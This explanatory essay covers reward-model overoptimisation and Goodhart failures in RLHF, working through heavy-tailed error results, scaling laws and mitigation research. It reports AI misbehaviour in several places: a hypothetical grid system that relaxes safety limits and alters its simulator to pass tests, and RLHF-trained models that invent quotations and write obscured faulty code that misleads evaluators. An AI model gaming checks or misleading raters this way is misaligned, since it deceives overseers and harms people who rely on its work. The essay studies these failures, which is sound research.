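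Causal failure happens when somebody changes the proxy directly and this doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes up space, so a reward model may learn to favour length. But padding an answer, even to an ordinary length, doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, a teacher can improve pupils' records by altering their grades, but the pupils won't have learned any more.

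Adversarial failure requires another agent with aims of its own. A maker of antacids could pay people to give high ratings to answers that recommend its tablets. The developer can also cause the problem by offering a bad incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Raters who earn a fixed sum per comparison have a similar reason to pick the longer answer without reading either. A trained model could also become the adversary by manipulating its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

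The three-answer example combines causal and extremal failure. It is causal because warmth raises the score without improving the answer, and extremal because answer C was so rare at the start that it barely affected the correlation.

### When noise does no harm

Let the proxy score be M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

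If an answer scores 4, how good should we expect it to be? G and ξ have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average they contribute equal amounts. Those amounts add up to 4, so the expected value of G is 2. When the variances differ, the general formula is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The left-hand side is the average of G among answers that score m. An answer that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. The score overstates quality by more as it rises, but a higher score always predicts a better answer.

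The score does become less useful for choosing among the best answers. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all answers, but about 0.27 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving while the correlation fades to zero. They also allow the goal and the error to be related, provided that the goal has the larger variance. The score and the goal then start out positively correlated, and when both are normally distributed, that is enough for the goal to keep rising.

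The formula also shows how to allow for noise. Suppose one rater scores an answer 4, and ten raters score another answer 3 on average. If each rating has an error variance of 1, the average of ten has an error variance of 0.1. The predicted qualities are 4/2 = 2 for the first answer and 3/1.1 ≈ 2.7 for the second, so the developer should choose the second answer even though its score is lower.

### Heavy-tailed errors

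Very large errors can be much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Wealth is usually heavy-tailed and adult height is not, which is why some people are a thousand times richer than average but nobody is three times the average height.

Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. About one answer in 10²³ has a quality above 10, while one in 1,000 has an error above 10. An answer that scores more than 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a very large error. As the developer raises the required score, the average quality of the answers that pass falls back towards the average for all answers.

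A heavy-tailed error does this only if its tail is heavier than the goal's. The argument that gave a quality of 2 for a score of 4 requires only that G and ξ have the same distribution, which can be any distribution with a finite mean, including the bell curve.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves several results of this kind, assuming that quality (the true goal) and error are independent. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, quality rises with the score and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, such as the 1/x³ rule, quality rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. The proof of this result requires the error to have a finite variance. If quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes an almost perfect guide to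 quality among the top answers.

When quality drops back, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top answers. An answer of quality 1 needs an error above 9 to score above 10, and an answer of quality 0 needs an error above 10. Under the 1/x³ rule, errors above 9 average 13.5 and errors above 10 average 15. Among answers that score above 10, those of quality 1 therefore average 14.5 and those of quality 0 average 15.

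El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how selective one can safely be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 but the error is heavy-tailed, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. If the error is normally distributed and the correlation is the same, their approximation suggests no concern until one keeps fewer than about one candidate in 50 billion. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also knows something about the tails of the error distribution.

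Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four possible outcomes. In the table, a goal with no upper limit counts as reaching its maximum if it grows without bound.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the score rises | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error, independent |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the score fades to zero | Normal goal and error, with the goal varying more |
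| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error, independent |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger for worse answers |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case where the correlation turns negative, so the same case can have different labels in the two papers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case drops the independence assumption. The worse the answer, the larger its error tends to be, so selecting for huge errors also selects for terrible answers. If the error follows a power law with exponent b, doubling the required score divides the goal's value by 2^(b−1), which is 4 when b is 3 and 8 when b is 4. A larger b means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail makes the result worse here, because when large errors are rarer, they occur almost only with very bad answers.

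El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. A developer who checked only the average and variance would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail is heaviest for the worst answers, and expected quality falls without limit as the required score rises.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that score while staying within that divergence.

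Suppose the starting model's answer has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x. The table shows three policies that each raise the average score by more than 1. Each policy occasionally gives a very high-scoring answer and otherwise behaves like the starting model, so nearly all of its answers stay the same.

| Answers the policy gives more often | How often it gives them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
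| Those that score above 10 | One time in 10 | 0.37 |
| Those that score above 1,000 | One time in 1,000 | 0.013 |
| Those that score above 1,000,000 | One time in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 |

The rarer an answer is, the higher its score can be and the less the policy has to change to raise its reward. If those extreme scores come entirely from error in the proxy, the policy's reward rises greatly but its answers to users get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

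The theorem for language models assumes that the starting model's scores have a finite mean and that each score depends only on the finished text. To conclude that quality doesn't improve, Kwa and colleagues also assume that true quality is light-tailed. They prove only that such policies exist, and training might never find one. They think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target than when the penalty has a fixed weight.

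Putting an upper limit on the score removes this problem but can create another. Profits from share trading are themselves heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### Can light-tailed errors be pushed hard?

Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy, such as a reward model's score, need not fail when its errors are light-tailed. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent, that the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and that the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit. Then the average quality of answers that score above a threshold on the proxy grows without limit as the threshold rises, so a developer can keep improving the answers by optimising the proxy harder.

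Measurements of real reward models give this reply some support. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and the other called Starling (7 billion). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

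They also searched directly for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

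The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of quality, but the reward model makes them only on middling answers. High scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so quality stops improving. The proxy in the three-answer example fails because the only answer scored too high is also the worst. Its errors have no tail, since none exceeds 0.28 in either direction.

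Errors from a rater's mood or a misclick are probably close to independent of quality, and collecting more ratings reduces them. More ratings won't remove a liking for warmth that raters share, and if a policy can use warmth to make up for missing facts, the error will be largest where the facts are worst. Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error depends on quality in this way, though they add that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa's group tested.

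### Goals with missing parts

A proxy can also fail by leaving out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes a world with limited resources in which the proxy covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. They identify conditions under which optimising any such fixed proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, with no limit on how much worse.

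Suppose an answer has ten units of space to divide between facts, f, and sympathy, s, and its value is ln f + ln s. An answer with eight units of facts and two of sympathy has a value of 2.8. If a developer optimises for sympathy alone, the value rises to 3.2 at an even split, then falls without limit as the facts disappear. It falls because sympathy takes space from facts, which it would not need to do if answers could be any length. The loss would have a limit if the worst possible answer were merely useless, but this formula treats an answer without facts as infinitely bad.

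RLHF can have this problem even though raters see the whole answer, because they can't reward qualities they are unable to check. If raters can't tell whether an answer has overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, their choices will carry almost no information about that mistake, and the reward model's scores will in effect leave it out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to a proxy that never changes. They show that relaxing their assumptions lets the person benefit from the system after all.

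### When is one reward a safe substitute for another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that would be safe however hard anyone optimised them. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

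In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy and harms the goal. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. In the three-answer example, A, B and C have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a new proxy scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 0.65 on both quality and score. A policy that always gives B averages 0.6 on quality and 0.8 on score. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the quality, because the proxy scores B too close to A.

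Skalse and colleagues prove that hacking is nearly always possible. If policies may choose among answers with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, requiring only that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. Training adjusts a language model's probabilities by small amounts, so this version is close to the real situation.

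The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. For example, if the only options are always A, always B and always C, any proxy that ranks the three answers correctly is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of the general theorem, under which every reward on a finite list has a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't identical to it, as long as the policies don't all lie on one line.

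*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the definition sets a very high standard. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach either policy and the loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that a particular proxy will do harm in practice.

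### From poor answers to catastrophe

Most known failures of this kind are harmless, like the boat that circled for points and never finished its race. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when such failures would become disastrous. They study systems whose reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them.

This model defines catastrophe by comparing two systems. One acts without any information about the world or the goal, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there, leaving things much as they were. The other understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange everything in ways nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between these two baselines. The danger in this model comes from competence, since an incompetent system can't do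 much damage.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can keep a fully competent system above the threshold only if it contains enough information about the true goal. The minimum number of bits is

(1/p) × KL(threshold‖baseline).

Here p is the average chance, across the environments a capable system might face, that it could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The KL term uses the two values as the probabilities of a yes-or-no event. The baseline is the average value that results from perfectly pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value.

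Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, which makes the KL term about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information, or about 290 megabytes, which a large company could supply. The alarming conclusion depends on much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a programming system might take terabytes, and that the developer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

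The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The system must maximise the proxy exactly, in a world it fully understands, and the developer must fix the proxy in advance. The true values of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, unrelated to what the system can attain. Independence is the hardest assumption to accept, because it means the system could learn nothing about how bad one blackout is from how bad another is. In a second theorem, outcomes are grouped, and all outcomes in a group have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, so grouping them may not raise p by much.

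Marklund and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system relaxes the limits to make shutdowns rarer, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The grid looks more reliable until it suffers a catastrophic blackout. A developer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the researchers think there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

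They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and a KL penalty that keeps the system close to the best policies it could choose without information. Some of those policies must also turn out better than others in the real environment. Then, however few bits the developer can provide, some proxy, optimised to the right level, does better than having no information. The three-answer example has such a level, at a k of about 29, but finding it required knowing the true quality of every answer, which a developer who needs a proxy doesn't know.

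## How far can a reward model be optimised before quality falls?

To find where quality peaks for a real language model, developers would have to pay people to judge new answers at every stage of training, and detecting small differences in quality takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human judges.

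Gao and his colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which researchers call the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

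The table shows how the best-of-n answer to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" changed with n when a small proxy scored the answers.

| n | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

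Scores on a single question, like this one, are erratic. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Optimising the proxy beyond the gold score's peak is called overoptimisation.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the following formulas fitted their results:

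Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results and differ between the two methods. A larger α makes the early climb steeper, and a larger β makes the fall come sooner.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β exp(α/β − 1).

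This example uses invented values of α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. That takes about 1,400 draws, using the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain would fall to zero only at d = 5, after about 200 billion draws. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5. Lowering β to 0.3 moves it to d = 10.3, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. A modest improvement in a reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

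Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after testing n only up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then tested n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Predicting new results is better evidence than fitting old ones, though sixty times as many draws raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They picked it after trying several others, and it can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because it makes the curve infinitely steep at the start.

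### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 on the test pairs. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, training on them four times reduced it to 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

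Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a KL divergence of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. In the paper's tests, best-of-n came close to this limit and three common training methods fell well short. But the tests measured the score that each method was optimising, and a method that raises a proxy efficiently can also exploit its errors efficiently. Best-of-n also needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt to get near the limit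 at the highest KL divergences.

### The same fall without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give an answer's score. The score is β, the weight of the penalty, times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the raters' choices.

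In direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, the policy acts as its own reward model, and it can still be overoptimised. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat the ones in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Many runs with weak penalties on that movement peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no fall with one of the methods. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, the form Gao's group had used for best-of-n. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less well established than the rise and fall.

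Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose that one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and neither sees C. If A and B start out equally likely, DPO's training loss is lowest when they stay equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them half the time, or by giving each of them 1% of the time and C the other 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a great many answers could take the place of C.

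### Stopping early

A KL penalty is the standard precaution, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it did no more than early stopping would have. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than policies trained without one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

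Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop. As a rough guide, in OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for finding the best n for best-of-n sampling, using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The procedure relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a decline is not inevitable.

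The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score, along with the top 0.1%, and the rest are bad. The chance of getting a good answer is then 30% with one draw, 39% with two, 12% with ten and almost 100% with 10,000, so it turns twice, first down and then up. The theorem does hold if quality itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer who stops at the first sign of decline will usually be right but may occasionally miss a second rise.

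The procedure also needs true scores, which the developer already had too few of. Some methods in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) use a substitute, such as an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about an answer. The survey adds that optimising less does not make an unreliable reward reliable.

### Retraining and combining reward models

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Suppose a developer does this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is

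R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Running k rounds instead of one produces a gain of βd log k. A total of three rounds therefore adds 1.1βd, and three more add only 0.7βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose five models give the stress answer to the ulcer question scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and all five give the infection answer 0.35. The stress answer has the higher average, 0.4, because of one model's mistake. If the developer uses each answer's lowest score instead, the infection answer wins, 0.35 to 0.2.

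Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between raters. Using the group's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models from their average score, removed all visible overoptimisation from best-of-n, even at 12,500 draws. The average alone did not when the data was mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, the two successful methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

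These labels came from a gold model, and the random errors that Coste's group added are the kind that combining models removes best. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons and had less success. Combining five reward models beat using one, especially when the five were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text). On a summarisation task, best-of-n with such a group beat the starting policy 90% of the time, against 85% with a single model. But all five models overvalued some of the same features. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the training comparisons, and summaries doubled in length.

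Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why this happens. As a developer averages more reward models trained in the same way, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn from their common average, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Errors that vary from model to model cancel out, but a shared bias toward lists stays in the average.

### How much more data buys

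Gao's group found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

The derivation treats optimisation as a selection problem. Each possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer collects comparisons before knowing the prompt, then must pick a relevant answer with a high score.

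The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A budget of K lets a policy pick the best of roughly e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons carry no information about any other answers. However the developer uses them, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

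Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get near these limits by comparing every pair within a small set of answers. For example, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers completely, since they form 4,950 pairs. The upper limit would allow for 10,000 answers, but the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. The logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100, so the gain would be only about 1.4 times as large. Random mistakes in the labels reduce the guaranteed gain but don't change the form of the rule.

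They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each training set, they searched for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the curve still accounted for about 95 to 96%.

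Ignoring the constants, the rule means that large gains require enormous amounts of data. To double √(log M), the developer has to quadruple log M, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer starting with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. Over the whole range of the experiment, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The fourth power depends on the exact form of the curve, and the evidence for that form is less decisive than the percentages make it seem. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Under that rule, doubling the gain would take the square of M, or 360,000 comparisons instead of 130 billion. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies, and growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse for every proxy. Returns therefore clearly diminish steeply, but the exact rate is uncertain.

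The rule also suggests that the KL budget, K, should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies raising K by about 2.3. With a smaller budget, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. A larger one brings no further achievable gain, and the policy may start to exploit any errors in the proxy.

This is more useful to a developer for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one. With 10,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, the guaranteed gain stops growing at a K of about 5, and the upper limit stops growing at about 10. For best-of-n, that range is roughly 400 to 50,000 draws. The fraction p is also unknown, since it describes how much a comparison made for one prompt reveals about another.

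The experiment was also narrower than the theory. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they measured the value of covering more prompts, not of collecting more comparisons per prompt. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left tests with policy training and human preferences to later work. The rule fitted even though gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed.

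### The gold score is also a proxy

Gao's gold model learned from the choices of InstructGPT's contractors, so it predicts people's approval. The proxies are smaller models that imitate its predictions, and the gap between the two curves measures only how badly they do so. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because people's labels can also differ from what people intend, and the experiment leaves that difference out.

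For the riddle, the gold model scored the correct answer, "a sponge", at 0.48 and the pothole answer at 0.55. By the experiment's standard, increasing the number of draws from 10 to 30,000 therefore improved the answer.

Later experiments have the same limitation because they use GPT-4 or a larger reward model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and with a general language model not trained on those comparisons. The general model's scores showed more overoptimisation. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the proxy is likely to share some of its mistakes, so its scores can make optimisation look safer than it is.

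If raters prefer the stress answer to the ulcer question, a gold model that accurately predicts their preferences will score that answer higher too. Training a larger proxy on more comparisons would then bring its scores closer to the gold scores and delay the fall in gold reward, but the policy would give the stress answer more often. To detect that error, somebody has to check the answers against the medical facts, as researchers have done in some experiments with human judges.

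## Does training for approval make answers more correct?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models on reading questions and programming problems with known correct answers. Human judges approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

### The tasks and the evaluators

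Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers. Several people working without a time limit had already identified the correct one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

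Wen and colleagues used three training signals. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such questions, and a general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

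The evaluators were more careful than typical raters. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. But the readers could only skim a 5,000-token passage, which takes about 15 minutes to read.

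| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

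Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the training signal, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

### How wrong answers became convincing

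The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more convincing afterward. When asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer. The RLHF version supported it with made-up quotations full of figures about the British and American economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, the model also sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. It contradicted itself less after RLHF.

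After training, faulty programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Each evaluator wrote three to five tests, and the faulty programs often passed them. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was neatly organised and the evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's.

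Training for approval can reward polish more than correctness, even if the model doesn't mean to deceive. Suppose a rater checks an answer thoroughly with probability q, and then approves of it only if it is correct. Otherwise the rater goes by appearance, approving of 80% of polished answers and 50% of plain ones. Making an answer correct then raises its chance of approval by q, and polishing it raises the chance by 0.3 × (1 − q). If the rater checks one answer in ten, correctness adds 10 percentage points and polish adds 27. Polish is also usually easier for a model to learn. For example, a model can make an answer look sourced by adding fake citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that looking sourced and being sourced can be told apart only when someone checks, and that developers who collect preferences tend to skip this expensive step.

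To test whether the training method itself was at fault, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. On the reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the model's arguments. The flawed rewards therefore caused most of the misleading effect.

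They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Other researchers had used a probe to spot faulty code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but a similar probe did little better than chance on Wen's programming model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a failure as evidence that the probe doesn't transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the model has some internal sign of its errors.

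### Confidence and length

Earlier studies had identified features that win approval whether or not an answer is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to rate the quality of 900 texts and another group to mark errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The people marking errors also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, probably because a refusal is obvious and a false statement takes work to find.

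In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. The paid raters missed more factual errors in the authoritative texts. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in normal ones, but the raters thought the cautious texts had more. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The missed errors suggest that raters reward confidence, though the correlation alone doesn't show this, since better answers may also sound more confident.

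Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained through RLHF came from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. For a set of conversations 27% remained, and for technical questions 53%, so the reward model had learned more than length in some settings.

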